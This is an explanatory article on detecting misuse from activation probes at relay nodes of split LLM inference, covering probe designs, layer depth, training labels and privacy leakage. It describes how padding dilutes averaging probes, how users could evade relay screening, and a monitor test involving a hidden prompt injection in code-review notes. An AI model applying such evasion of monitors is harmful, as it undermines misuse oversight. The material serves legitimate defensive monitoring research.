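# Detecting harmful requests from the intermediate activations that relay nodes hold

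## What a relay node receives

A large language model produces text one piece at a time by passing numbers through many layers. The largest models do not fit on an ordinary computer, so some operators split the layers into consecutive groups and run each group on a different machine, often one owned by a stranger. Only the first and last machines handle words. Each machine in between, called a relay node, receives lists of numbers called activations, runs its own layers on them and passes the resulting lists on.

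Companies that run a whole model on their own hardware can screen requests for misuse, such as help with malware or weapons, by reading them. A relay node receives intermediate activations instead of text. It is unclear whether its operator could reliably detect harmful requests from these activations without also gaining the ability to read everyone's prompts. Nobody appears to have published a test of a misuse detector limited to what a relay holds. The relevant evidence comes from detectors that companies run inside models they serve whole, and from privacy research that tries to reconstruct prompts from one machine in the chain. Applying either to a relay requires some inference, and how much depends on what the relay receives.

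### Why anyone splits a model

BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, takes up 352 GB of graphics memory at two bytes per parameter, while a modest gaming card has 8 GB. In *Petals*, Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues (2022) calculated that 44 such cards could hold the model, or 22 with the parameters compressed to one byte each. Memory is the bottleneck, since they estimate that a single consumer card has enough processing power to run a full step of BLOOM in under a second. Their system, also called Petals, pools volunteers' cards over the internet. Anyone can join as a client to use the model, as a server to host some of its layers, or as both.

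Engineers call this division by layers pipeline parallelism. The main alternative, tensor parallelism, gives every machine a slice of every layer, so all the machines must exchange results after each layer. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) identifies this exchange as the main overhead of tensor parallelism. A pipeline stage hands over its output only once, after its last layer. In *Planetary-Scale Inference* (2025), Prime Intellect, a company that builds decentralised AI infrastructure, chose pipelines because they need little communication and the public internet is slow.

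Parallax is a newer system of this type, from the company Gradient and academic partners. Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran it on seven machines with gaming graphics cards, spread over several data centres. Its scheduler keeps chains short because each extra hop over the network adds more time than the extra card saves. A chain of two machines has only a first and a last, so it has no middle node where requests could be monitored.

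### From words to vectors and back

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number. It first looks up each token in a table (the embedding) and replaces it with a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. From then on, the model works only with vectors, one per token.

Each layer updates every token's vector in two steps. An operation called self-attention mixes some information from earlier tokens into each vector, and a small network then processes each vector separately. Both steps add their result to the vector instead of replacing it. If h(i) is a token's vector after layer i, then h(i) = h(i−1) + f(i), where f(i) is what layer i computed from this vector and those of earlier tokens. The activation after layer 40 is therefore the original embedding plus the additions from all 40 layers. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

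Each token in these models attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The vector at the tenth token therefore depends only on the first ten tokens, and only the vector at the last token of a prompt can reflect the whole request.

After the final layer, the unembedding turns the last token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks one token, usually with some randomness, as the next piece of the answer.

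### One request, four machines

Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers and uses 8,192 numbers per token. It can be divided evenly among four machines. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies a four-way split of this kind. Machine A is the user's own computer and holds the embedding and layers 1 to 20. The relays are machine B, which holds layers 21 to 40, and machine C, which holds layers 41 to 60. Machine D holds layers 61 to 80 and the unembedding.

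If the user submits a prompt of 1,000 tokens, A looks up 1,000 embeddings, runs its twenty layers on all of them together and sends B a table with 1,000 rows and 8,192 columns. B runs its layers and sends C a table of the same shape, and C does the same for D. D runs the remaining layers, applies the unembedding to the last row and picks the first token of the answer. This phase, called the prefill, takes one pass through the chain however long the prompt is.

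To generate the second token, D sends the first one back to A, which looks up its embedding and runs layers 1 to 20 on that single vector. The resulting vector passes through B, C and D as before, and D picks the next token. The chain repeats this process, called decoding, until the answer is complete. The machines don't have to resend the prompt because each one has stored the keys and values for its own attention operations in a key-value cache.

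A relay receives activations for the answer as well as the prompt, because every generated token is fed back into the model's first layer except the last, which ends the generation. *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2025) models an n-token answer as one prefill pass and n − 1 decoding passes. For a 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, a relay therefore receives 1,499 vectors, 1,000 for the prompt and 499 for the answer.

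The order in which activations arrive matters for a monitor. B has the activations for the entire prompt before any of the answer is generated, and generation cannot start until B passes its output on. During the answer, B receives the vector for each token only after D has picked that token and A has received it.

B can also receive vectors for text that nobody reads. Petals supports beam search, in which the client develops several continuations in parallel and drops the weaker ones, so the servers also process the continuations that are dropped. Clients can also put learned vectors in front of the prompt, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, and those vectors need not correspond to any words.

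### How much data that is

Each token's vector has 8,192 numbers at two bytes each, or 16,384 bytes, so the vectors for a 1,000-token prompt total about 16 MB at a cut layer (the point where activations leave one machine for the next). The 499 answer vectors add about 8 MB, sent 16 KB at a time. Wider models need more. Borzunov and colleagues give 24 KiB per token for GPT-3 and OPT-175B, which use 12,288 numbers per token.

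A relay can easily handle this traffic. At 100 Mbit/s, the connection speed that Petals' developers recommend for servers, 16 MB takes a little over a second. Petals also compresses activations to one byte per number, which halves the traffic with no noticeable effect on the generated text, although a monitor would then have to work from the compressed version. Decoding requires much less bandwidth. On the Petals package page, the developers advertise up to 6 tokens per second for Llama 2 70B, which comes to roughly 100 KB per second without compression.

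A thousand tokens of English take up about 4 KB as plain text, and their activations are about four thousand times larger. A relay therefore receives more than a compressed summary of the request, but size alone does not prove that the words are recoverable.

B also holds a key-value cache, which contains two more vectors per token for each of its twenty layers. With ordinary attention, the cache is forty times the size of the incoming data. Llama 2 70B shares keys and values among attention heads, which reduces this to about five times. An operator would need very little storage to keep a copy of the 16 MB.

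B also computes every layer from 21 to 40, so its operator can attach a probe, the small classifier that would do the detecting, to any of these twenty layers. Petals servers with small GPUs have fewer layers to choose from. If BLOOM's 70 layers are spread over 22 machines, each machine gets about three. Petals' *FAQ* explains how operators can pin a server to a particular range of layers, which helps if a monitor works best at a certain depth, but also helps an operator who wants to snoop.

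The software does not hide these intermediate values, and Petals' developers regard access to them as a selling point. *Petals* (2023) notes that users can insert small trained modules between layers because each block's inputs and outputs travel over the network. A probe would be a similar module, but the relay's operator would install it and the user might not know.

### Does really nobody see the text?

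At least one machine running a split model has to handle the text, because words must be turned into vectors and vectors back into words. The description of split models as systems in which no party sees the text, which people sometimes give, is therefore not literally true. Which machines do these conversions varies by system, and this affects what each party could monitor.

In Petals, the client holds the input and output embeddings, which make up less than 3% of BLOOM's parameters. In the sample code that Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues published, the client looks up the embeddings and samples the next token locally. The client and server send each other arrays of numbers, according to a developer note from Petals (2023).

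The user doesn't always run the client, though. In Sun and colleagues' model of Petals-style networks, the client may be a proxy server that submits requests for other people. The Petals developers built one such proxy, a public chat website. The visitor's browser sends ordinary text to a web server, which runs the Petals client. Whoever operates that server can read every conversation and could screen it with an ordinary text filter. Monitoring at the relays adds little there, unless the operator is unwilling to screen or nobody trusts the operator to do it. Monitoring is much more useful when the person making the request runs the client, because then nobody else has the text, and someone making a harmful request has a reason to hide it.

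In the scheme that Qu and colleagues describe, the client holds the embedding and the last participant, D in the example above, holds the unembedding. D picks each token of the answer, so it can read the answer as text. D never receives the prompt as text, but an answer that gives instructions for making something usually reveals the question.

Tong and colleagues do not specify which machine performs either step in Parallax. Their scheduler treats the model as only the layers between the two steps. It picks a path of graphics cards from the first layer to the last and keeps the user's session on that path for the duration of the request. If the card with the first layer also does the embedding lookup, its operator receives the prompt itself, as a list of token numbers.

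A model can also be split between just two machines, a personal device and a cloud server. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a split between a trusted local device and a single untrusted server, and contrasts it with Petals, which pools machines from many parties. If the server does the unembedding, the cloud provider gets the answer token by token. The provider is in a relay's position if the device runs both ends of the model, although it probably runs most of the layers and sees every request from every customer.

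A Petals client runs no layers of its own, so it sends the token embeddings straight to the first server. These vectors come from a public table with one row per token, and anyone with the table can match each vector to its token. Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that peers serving the first layers can use their inputs to recover the tokens, and advised people with sensitive data to use only servers they trust or set up a private network. In Qu and colleagues' arrangement, the client runs the first group of layers itself, so the prompt does not leak as easily.

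The later Petals README doesn't limit its warning to peers serving the model's first layers. It asks users not to process sensitive data on the public network because peers serving model layers could "recover input data and model outputs or modify them", and it refers readers to a project wiki page on security, privacy and AI safety. Later work by Qu and colleagues supports the broader warning, since they recovered most of a prompt's tokens from activations three quarters of the way up a 65-billion-parameter model.

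No one sends text to a relay in the middle of the chain, but its operator can often work out the text from the activations the relay receives.

### Two assumptions

Most research on split models assumes that an attacker's node is "honest-but-curious", a term from cryptography. Such a node computes its layers and passes on the result correctly, but its operator tries to learn what they can from the data. This is a mild assumption, and Petals' developers also worry about servers that return wrong results to manipulate someone's output or to collect a reward for work they skipped.

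A relay that screens for misuse is honest-but-curious by definition, because it does its job correctly while also inspecting the data. Outsiders cannot tell an operator who computes one harmfulness score per request from one who reconstructs prompts, because both return the correct activations. A promise that the operator looks at nothing else therefore needs support beyond the relay's visible behaviour.

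The other common assumption is that the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. Qu and colleagues argue that this covers most real use, since the owner of a proprietary model would have to give strangers pieces of it. The models listed on the project page of Gradient's *Parallax* seem to support this, as they include DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss, all of them open-weight.

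Open weights make the monitor much easier to build. The operator of B can rent a large machine for a day, run the public model on thousands of harmful and harmless prompts, record the vectors at layers 20 to 40 and train a probe on them, without using any real user's requests. The same weights give anyone who wants to spy on users everything they need to practise reconstructing prompts from the vectors. Restricting who gets the weights therefore seems unlikely to give a relay one ability without the other.

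Qu and colleagues also consider clients who privately fine-tune the public model with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the existing layers. The client sends each participant only the additions for its own layers, so B has the public model and its own additions but not A's. A probe trained on the public model would then receive vectors from a slightly different model.

*Unextractable Protocol Models* drops the assumption altogether. No participant holds a full set of weights, and the system periodically applies new random, invertible transformations at the boundaries between machines without changing the model's overall output. The design is meant to stop participants from assembling a stolen copy of the model, but a probe fitted before one of these changes would presumably also stop working after it.

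### Four questions

Asking whether relays could detect harmful requests runs together four things that can come apart:

1. Do the activations at the relay's layers carry the information that separates harmful requests from harmless ones?
2. Can a detector extract that information accurately enough, on real traffic, for someone to act on the result?
3. Can the relay's operator use the detector without also being able to read the request?
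4. Would the people who run relays actually use it?

Everything C and D compute about the request comes from vectors that passed through B. If the complete model refuses a request for a nerve agent recipe, or answers it competently, those vectors must contain whatever distinguishes that request from a question about gardening. This holds at every layer, for any model that can tell the two requests apart. But a small probe may not be able to find the distinction at layer 20. The later layers may have to process the vectors much further before a simple classifier can detect it, and only measurement can show where that happens.

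Detecting harmful requests accurately is harder than showing that activations contain information about harm. Harmful requests are probably a small fraction of traffic, so a probe that does very well on a balanced test set can still produce mostly false alarms when nearly all requests are harmless. The probe also has to work on requests unlike those in its training data. How accurate it needs to be depends on what happens after a request is flagged, since more errors are acceptable if a flag leads to a second check than if it leads to a ban.

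The relay never receives the text of a request, but with open weights and a mid-stack relay, the operator could still recover the text from the activations. The operator may refrain from doing so, but that is a policy the user can't verify. A technical guarantee would have to change what the relay receives, or what its operator can do with it, and still leave enough information for the probe to work.

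Adoption gets the least attention and may be the main obstacle to screening. According to Petals, people host layers to speed up their own use of the model or to give something back, and the developers planned a points system to reward hosting. None of this gives hosts a reason to screen strangers' requests. A volunteer who installs a probe takes on extra work and some responsibility for what it finds. The client software builds its chain from the fastest servers, and a user who wants to avoid screening can download the same model and set up a private network with friends.

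## Choosing the layer and the form of the probe

Before training a probe, a relay's operator has to choose which layer's activations to use and how to turn thousands of vectors, one per token, into a single score. Three companies have published their choices for models that they serve whole. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for its Gemini models, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's for Claude, and *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026) describes Reflection AI's for Beam. Only Beam is open-weight, so it is the only one of these models that volunteers' relays could run. Reflection released the weights on 16 October 2026 (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*).

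### Scoring one token

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number in a token's vector by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. If x is the vector, w the list of weights and b the constant, the token's score is:

s = w·x + b

A higher score means that the vector looks more like those from harmful training examples. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), turns the score into a number between 0 and 1, and the operator flags anything above some threshold. For Llama 2 70B, the probe has 8,193 learned numbers, one for each number in the vector plus the constant.

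A weighted sum cannot easily capture features that are harmful only in combination. Malware and strangers' computers are both normal topics for a security engineer, but a request to put malware on a stranger's computer is harmful. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, can learn such combinations. It converts x into a shorter vector y, and the probe applies its weights to y instead of x. Google's probes use an MLP with two layers of 100 units each.

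### Finding a few harmful tokens in a long text

Suppose a prompt contains a harmful request 20 tokens long. The probe gives each of those tokens a score of +5 and every other token −1, and the operator flags any prompt that scores above zero. Whether the probe catches the request depends on how it combines the token scores.

The most basic method is to average them. For a prompt of n tokens, leaving out the constant:

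score = (1/n) × Σ w·x(j), summing over all tokens j

If the whole prompt is 40 tokens long, the average is +2 and the operator gets an alert. At 1,000 tokens the average is −0.88 and the request gets through, so anyone can defeat this probe by pasting in enough harmless text.

An attention probe uses a weighted average, and learns which tokens should get the most weight:

score = Σ exp(q·y(j)) × (v·y(j)) / Σ exp(q·y(j))

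The learned vector v determines each token's score and q its weight. A probe can have several such pairs, called heads, and add up their results. If q·y(j) is 5 for the harmful tokens and 0 for the others, each harmful token gets about 148 times the weight of a harmless one. In the 1,000-token prompt, the request has 75% of the total weight and the score is +3.5. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it has only 0.3% of the weight and the score drops to −0.98. An attention probe works with much more padding than a plain average does, but it also fails when there is enough padding.

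A probe can avoid dilution by taking a maximum over tokens. MultiMax, the version by Kramár and colleagues, adds together the highest v·y(j) from each head, so the harmful request scores +5 however much text surrounds it. But a single misjudged token can then cause a false alarm. If harmless tokens cross the threshold once in a million, independently of each other, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% for a 1,000-token prompt and 59% for a 900,000-token prompt.

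The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments is a compromise. It computes an attention-weighted average over every run of w consecutive tokens and takes the highest one:

score = max over t of [Σ α(j) v(j) / Σ α(j)], summing over tokens j = t − w + 1 to t

Here v(j) is a token's score and α(j) its attention weight. Google used windows of ten tokens. The 20-token request fills a window and scores +5. A window with one stray token at +5 and nine at −1 averages −0.4 if the weights are equal, so it doesn't cause an alert, but it could if the stray token had a high attention weight. An attacker might also scatter the harmful words so that no window contains many of them, although the model's attention makes this harder by carrying information from earlier tokens into later vectors.

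Linear probes can use a similar kind of smoothing, called an exponential moving average:

m(j) = α s(j) + (1 − α) m(j − 1)

The final score is the highest m(j). Kramár and colleagues tested this with α = 0.5, which smooths very little. In the example, one stray token would lift the average from −1 to +2. Anthropic's linear probe averages over 16 tokens during training, and Cunningham and colleagues found that much shorter and much longer windows both did worse. They switch to a moving average when the probe is running because a moving average requires storing only one number between tokens.

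Kramár and colleagues tested these designs on very long prompts. They padded cyber-attack requests with code from several repositories and put the request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. They padded harmless coding questions in the same way, to more than 900,000 tokens on average. The probes in this table had been trained only on short prompts.

| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
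|---|---|---|
| Average, linear | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest moving average, linear | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest token for each head (MultiMax) | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |

These figures also depend on each probe's threshold, which the researchers set using short prompts. The pattern is still what the formulas predict: the two probes that average over the whole text miss nearly all the harmful prompts, while the maximum-based designs catch nearly all of them but tend to flag too many harmless ones. A version of MultiMax with 20 heads instead of 10 flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

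An attention probe trained on long text missed 1.3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts, about the same as the ten-token window. But it cost 22 times as much to train. Someone building a probe for a volunteer network probably can't afford that, so the window design seems like a better starting point.

### A probe with memory

Reflection's Iris Cyber Probe is recurrent, which means that it keeps a running summary of the conversation and updates it at every token. It has four steps:

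1. It rescales the 5,120 numbers in Beam's activation vector to a standard size.
2. It multiplies them by a learned matrix to get 64 features, and passes these through a simple nonlinear function.
3. It uses the features to update 128 running numbers, which start at zero in each conversation.
4. It takes a weighted sum of the 128 numbers, which gives the score for that token.

The third step uses a minGRU, a simplified recurrent network. In its basic form, each of the 128 numbers follows this rule:

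h(t) = (1 − z(t)) × h(t − 1) + z(t) × c(t)

The probe computes both z(t), which lies between 0 and 1, and c(t) from the current token's 64 features. This is again a moving average, but the smoothing factor z(t) now varies from token to token. The running number barely changes when z(t) is close to 0 and is almost entirely replaced by c(t) when z(t) is close to 1. The probe can therefore learn to keep a suspicious detail through routine text and drop it when the conversation moves on.

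Alfano and colleagues give an example in which a user describes a destructive job as routine "billing offboarding". The user first asks the model to check and list what it will wipe, and Iris does not flag this message. Later, the user asks the model to overwrite a financial ledger so that nobody can recover it. Iris flags that message, and then the model's reasoning and the command it writes.

The probe is small, and its size follows almost entirely from the dimensions above:

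| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | one per input | 5,120 |
| Projection to 64 features | 5,120 × 64 + 64 | 327,744 |
| minGRU | 2 × (64 × 128 + 128) | 16,640 |
| Output | 128 + 1 | 129 |
| Total | | 349,633 |

Alfano and colleagues report 349,697 parameters. The 64 unaccounted for could come from a second rescaling step, applied to the features. Nearly 94% of the parameters are in the projection, so the probe's size depends mostly on the width of the model. The same design for Llama 2 70B would have about 550,000 parameters. At two bytes each, they would take up 1.1 MB, less than the activations for a hundred tokens.

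To measure how much the memory helps, Alfano and colleagues compared six designs using a version of AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. Their version covers only false positive rates up to 10%, since nobody would run a detector with a higher rate, and is rescaled so that guessing still gives 0.5.

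Iris scored 0.884 at picking out the harmful passages within a conversation, compared with 0.835 for an MLP probe that processes each token separately and 0.786 for an attention probe. The attention probe's result makes sense because it averages over everything so far. Once it has given a harmful passage a lot of weight, its output stays high through the harmless text that follows.

The differences were much smaller when the task was to detect whether a conversation contained any harm at all. Iris scored 0.950, the MLP 0.939 and the attention probe 0.930. A probe without its own memory probably does so well because Beam has already mixed earlier text into each token's vector. The MLP probe reads a different layer from Iris, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. The simpler probe might be good enough for a relay operator who only wants to know which sessions deserve a closer look.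 Memory matters more if the operator wants to interrupt harmful answers and let refusals through.

Iris uses separate thresholds for what the user asks and what the model provides, which would be awkward to copy at a relay because the operator has to know which tokens came from the user and which from the model. A company serving the whole model can check the text. A relay receives the prompt as one batch and the answer one token at a time, which is enough to separate the two in the first exchange. In later exchanges, the batch can also include the model's earlier answers and the output of any tools it has used. The operator would have to train a second probe to tell these apart, or accept one threshold for everything.

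### Is one slice of layers enough?

Google and Reflection each use a single layer. Kramár and colleagues took activations from halfway through the model and report no comparison with other depths. Iris reads the input to Beam's block 26. Blocks are layers numbered from zero, so this input is the output of the first 26 layers. Alfano and colleagues don't state how many layers Beam has, so it is unclear whether this is near the middle.

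They picked layer 26 after trying layers 23, 26 and 30 with each of their six probe designs. Iris and both pure attention designs did best at 26. The other three, including the MLP, did best at 30. No design did best at 23, which is weak evidence against going earlier. But the paper lists only the best layer for each design, and the other layers may have been almost as good. The three layers are also close enough together that a relay with twenty layers could hold all of them, so the test doesn't show whether a node near the start or end of the model could detect harmful requests.

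Still, these two probes are encouraging for relays. Iris ran on machines that held all of Beam, but it used only one vector per token, from one layer. A relay holding block 26 computes or receives the same vector. If the model is split just before that block, the vector arrives over the network and the operator doesn't need to run any layers to get it.

Anthropic's results are less encouraging. Its linear probe joins the activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 into one long vector. Cunningham and colleagues tested it on about 7,000 attempts to get information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and about 1.4% of the attempts succeeded. Probes that used fewer layers consistently did worse. A relay's operator would want to know how much worse a probe does with a block of twenty neighbouring layers, but the overall trend doesn't show that.

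One plausible reason extra layers help is that they let a probe separate what different layers added. A probe on layer 40 alone sees only the sum of everything added to the residual stream so far. A probe that reads layers 21 and 40 can give them opposite weights, which cancels everything up to layer 21 and leaves what layers 22 to 40 added. Relay B in the Llama 2 70B example could do this. A linear probe on all twenty of its layers would need about 164,000 weights.

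Several relays could also run an all-layer linear probe together. The score for a token is a sum with one term per layer:

s = w(1)·h(1) + w(2)·h(2) + … + w(80)·h(80) + b

Here h(i) is the token's vector after layer i, and w(i) is the set of weights for that layer. Each machine can compute the terms for its own layers, add them to a running total and pass the total along with the activations. This would add two or four bytes per token to a 16 KB message. The method follows from the formula, but Cunningham and colleagues did not test it.

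The main difficulty is trust. A user trying to avoid detection controls the first layers and could send a false total. The relays could leave those layers out, but the score would be somewhat less accurate. They would also have to trust each other. The complete score would exist only at the end of the chain, whereas a relay that reads only its own layers can act on its own before it passes anything on.

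### Early, middle and late nodes

A node at the start of the model holds the least useful activations for a probe. The first server in Petals, for example, receives bare token embeddings. A linear probe gives each one a fixed score, so averaging over the prompt amounts to counting words from a weighted list. "Kill" gets the same score whether the user wants to kill a frozen program or a neighbour. Adding an MLP doesn't help, because each vocabulary entry still gets one fixed score. A recurrent probe could learn something about word order, but it would have to do so from scratch, because the language model hasn't processed the prompt yet.

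This matters little for detection, because that server's operator can recover the prompt anyway and run an ordinary text classifier on it.

Somewhere above this, the vectors start to reflect what the user means. The evidence is thinnest on where that happens for harmful requests. Kramár and colleagues give one depth, Alfano and colleagues give three neighbouring ones, and the main finding from Cunningham and colleagues is about how many layers to use. None of this shows how well a probe would work a tenth or a quarter of the way up the model.

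The evidence for probing is strongest for nodes in the middle. In the four-machine split of Llama 2 70B, the halfway point is the output of layer 40. B computes this vector and C receives it, so both could probe at the depth that Google chose. That depth worked for Gemini and may not be the best one for Llama, but it would be surprising if it were useless.

It is harder to predict how well a probe will work on late nodes. By then the model has done most of its processing and has probably formed any decision to refuse. But the last layers also prepare the next-token prediction, and information about the request as a whole may become harder for a small probe to pick out. Three of Reflection's designs worked best at the latest position available to them, which hints that probing somewhat later can help. The last machine, D, can screen the answer as text, so it needs a probe mainly for the prompt.

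A network needs a good probe at only one relay, provided that relay is at a useful depth, because it receives every token the probe needs. In a long chain of small machines holding about three layers each, only a few nodes would be at a useful depth. Each layer also arranges its information differently, so a probe works only for the layer it was trained on, and an operator who moves to other layers needs another probe.

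With open weights, an operator could avoid most of this guesswork by training a probe on each of Llama 2 70B's 80 layers and plotting the results. Storage is the main difficulty, since a 1,000-token prompt produces about 1.3 GB of activations across all layers. Kramár and colleagues recommend saving activations to disk when a probe uses a single layer. For many layers, Cunningham and colleagues found it faster to rerun the model during training and test several probes at once.

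### Do the activations have to come from the original run?

A probe trained on replayed conversations has to work on activations from live requests. Alfano and colleagues, for example, trained Iris on the activations Beam produced when they passed recorded conversations through it. Other models had generated many of those conversations.

In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested how much worse a monitor performs when it gets activations from an altered replay. Their main task concerned sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user. They gave a model an anecdote from an online forum and a hint about what the user thought, then asked whether the writer of the anecdote was in the wrong. The monitor had to tell whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. In a second task, a model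 reviewed a proposed software change whose notes contained a hidden instruction to accept it (a prompt injection). The monitor had to tell whether the model would have rejected the change without that instruction.

They trained separate monitors on four kinds of activations, always to predict what happened in the original run:

- activations from the original conversation
- activations from the same words, packed into a single message with labels for who said what
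- activations from the same conversation, preceded by a note that it was a replay
- activations from a reworded version

On the sycophancy task, across four models with 12 to 32 billion parameters, monitors using the original activations reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. Both replays with the exact wording reached 0.95 to 0.97. On both tasks, the original activations scored at most 0.014 higher than the best alternative, which means they correctly ordered at most about 14 more of every 1,000 random pairs of one positive and one negative case.

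Rewording lowered performance more, and those monitors scored 0.87 to 0.91 on sycophancy, 0.07 to 0.10 below the originals. The original activations also helped more when rewording the anecdote changed what the model would have said without the hint, so the exact words mattered when the model's decision was close.

The exact-wording results suggest that a relay's probe should not lose much just from being trained on faithful replays. Even the "original" activations in this experiment came from replaying the exact prompt and answer in the original format. Oldfield and colleagues checked that this gave nearly the same results as using the values stored during the live run.

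However, the monitors were very different from a relay's probe. They were sets of small trainable matrices spread throughout the model, switched on after the conversation to answer a yes-or-no question about it, and they could use stored information from every layer. Oldfield and colleagues chose this design partly because a probe on selected layers might fail if those layers don't show the behaviour clearly. A relay has the same problem, and its operator can't tell from these results how serious it is.

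The original activations probably matter less for detecting misuse than for these tasks. Whether a model would have changed its answer depends on the model, and the transcript may contain few clues. A careful reader can usually tell from the text whether someone is asking for help with an attack, because that depends mostly on the request, and a reworded request for malware is still a request for malware. I expect rewording to hurt a misuse probe less than it hurt these monitors, but neither task tests this.

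If that is right, someone with the text can run it through the same model and do roughly as well as someone with the activations. The case for a probe at a relay then depends much more on the relay not receiving the text than on the possibility that activations reveal intentions the words do not.

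## Training the probe and testing it on unfamiliar traffic

With public weights, the operator of relay B, which runs layers 21 to 40 of Llama 2 70B, can train a probe on text that someone else has labelled. The steps are:

1. Collect labelled prompts and conversations, including harmless ones on sensitive subjects.
2. Put them in the format the network uses, with the same markers between the user's messages and the model's.
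3. Run them through the model as far as the chosen layer and save the vectors.
4. Adjust the probe's weights until its scores match the labels.
5. Set a threshold and count the errors on text that played no part in the training.

Recording activations at layer 40 of Llama 2 70B requires running only the first half of the model, because layer 40 doesn't depend on layers 41 to 80. Alfano and colleagues trained Iris, Reflection AI's probe for cyber misuse, on 2.1 billion tokens. Running that many tokens through half of Llama would take about 1.5 × 10^20 operations, or roughly 100 hours on a graphics card that sustains 400 trillion operations per second. The saved vectors would fill 35 TB per layer. A volunteer could start with much less data. Kramár and colleagues trained most of Google's Gemini probes on 3,175 prompts. At 1,000 tokens each, the Llama activations for that many prompts would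 fill about 52 GB per layer.

Fitting the probe means reducing its loss, which grows as the scores get further from the labels. If the probe assigns probability p to harm, the usual loss is −log p for a harmful example and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one. A harmful prompt with p = 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the total loss, and one with p = 0.1 adds about 2.3.

The result also depends on the random weights that training starts from. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 starting points and kept whichever did best on a separate validation set. This lowered their weighted error measure by 0.008 on average compared with a typical starting point. Switching from an averaged linear probe to the best design lowered it by 0.039, so choosing a good design should come before trying many starting points.

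Operators with few labelled examples have other options. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) recommends prompted probing, which gives the model a description of the monitoring task along with the text, then probes the resulting activations. This needs less training data and generalises well, but it doesn't suit a relay like B, because the description and the user's prompt have to interact in every layer and B doesn't run layers 1 to 20. When compute is limited, the paper recommends probing the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns without labels to describe each activation as a mixture of a few features from a large dictionary. B could run one of these on its own vectors.

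Detection is even possible without labels. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, picked out individual neurons in open-weight models based on what makes them fire and what they contribute to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

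### Labelling conversations or passages

A probe scores every token, but most datasets have one label per prompt or conversation. Copying that label to every token would teach the probe that the greeting at the start of a harmful conversation is harmful too. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving more weight to the tokens that currently score highest. In the version that Alfano and colleagues use, the weight of token t is:

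α(t) = exp(s(t)/η) / Σ exp(s(j)/η), summing over all tokens j in the labelled text

Suppose one token in twenty scores +2 and the rest score 0. With η = 0.5, the high-scoring token gets 74% of the weight, and with η = 0.1, the value for Iris, it gets practically all of it. Training on harmful text then raises the scores of the most suspicious tokens and barely changes those of the greeting. In harmless text, it lowers the scores of the tokens closest to causing a false alarm. Cunningham and colleagues found that this weighting and the smoothing of scores were both crucial to their probe's performance.

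Alfano and colleagues also labelled smaller units, using a language model to divide each conversation into passages that each covered one request, action or explanation. For each passage, a judge model worked through a fixed set of questions about Reflection's cyber policy, using only the conversation up to that point. When it was uncertain, it moved to more specific questions or followed both branches, and a passage got a label only if every branch gave the same answer. Fewer than one in a thousand of the test passages from users and the model were left unlabelled.

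To measure the effect of this extra work, they trained pairs of probes that differed only in whether each passage or each conversation had a label. The scores below are again AUROCs limited to false positive rates up to 10%.

| Training labels | Finding harmful requests | Finding harmful help from the model | Finding harmful conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per passage | 0.900 | 0.863 | 0.947 |
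| One per conversation | 0.641 | 0.614 | 0.958 |

In all three trained pairs, passage labels were essential for locating harm, but conversation labels worked slightly better for detecting whether there was any. A relay operator who only wants to know which sessions to review can therefore use ordinary public datasets, which saves considerable work, but stopping a harmful answer partway through requires passage labels.

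Iris's recurrent probe benefited more from extra training data than the simpler MLP probe did. The two were about equally good at locating harm with 10,000 labelled passages, but the recurrent probe then pulled ahead and was still improving at a million. There seems to be little reason to choose it when the training set is small.

### Iris against models that read the text

Iris's full training set has 52,387 conversations, and 24,322 of them contain at least one harmful passage. More than half of the conversations, 27,994, come from deployment. Another 17,212 are synthetic, with a language model playing a user who tries to get an agent to do something, and the remaining 7,181 come from two vendors, Gray Swan and Handshake. The median conversation length is 18,600 tokens.

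The test set has 6,282 further conversations. Alfano and colleagues compared Iris with three general-purpose language models that received the same passages as text, along with everything before them and a description of the cyber policy. The researchers tested two settings, choosing each detector's thresholds so that it flagged at most 5% or at most 1% of harmless conversations in a validation set. At the 5% setting, Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found more of the harmful passages than the other two language models.

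| | Iris, 5% setting | Kimi K3, 5% setting | Iris, 1% setting | Kimi K3, 1% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages found | 93.1% | 72.7% | 65.0% | 27.7% |
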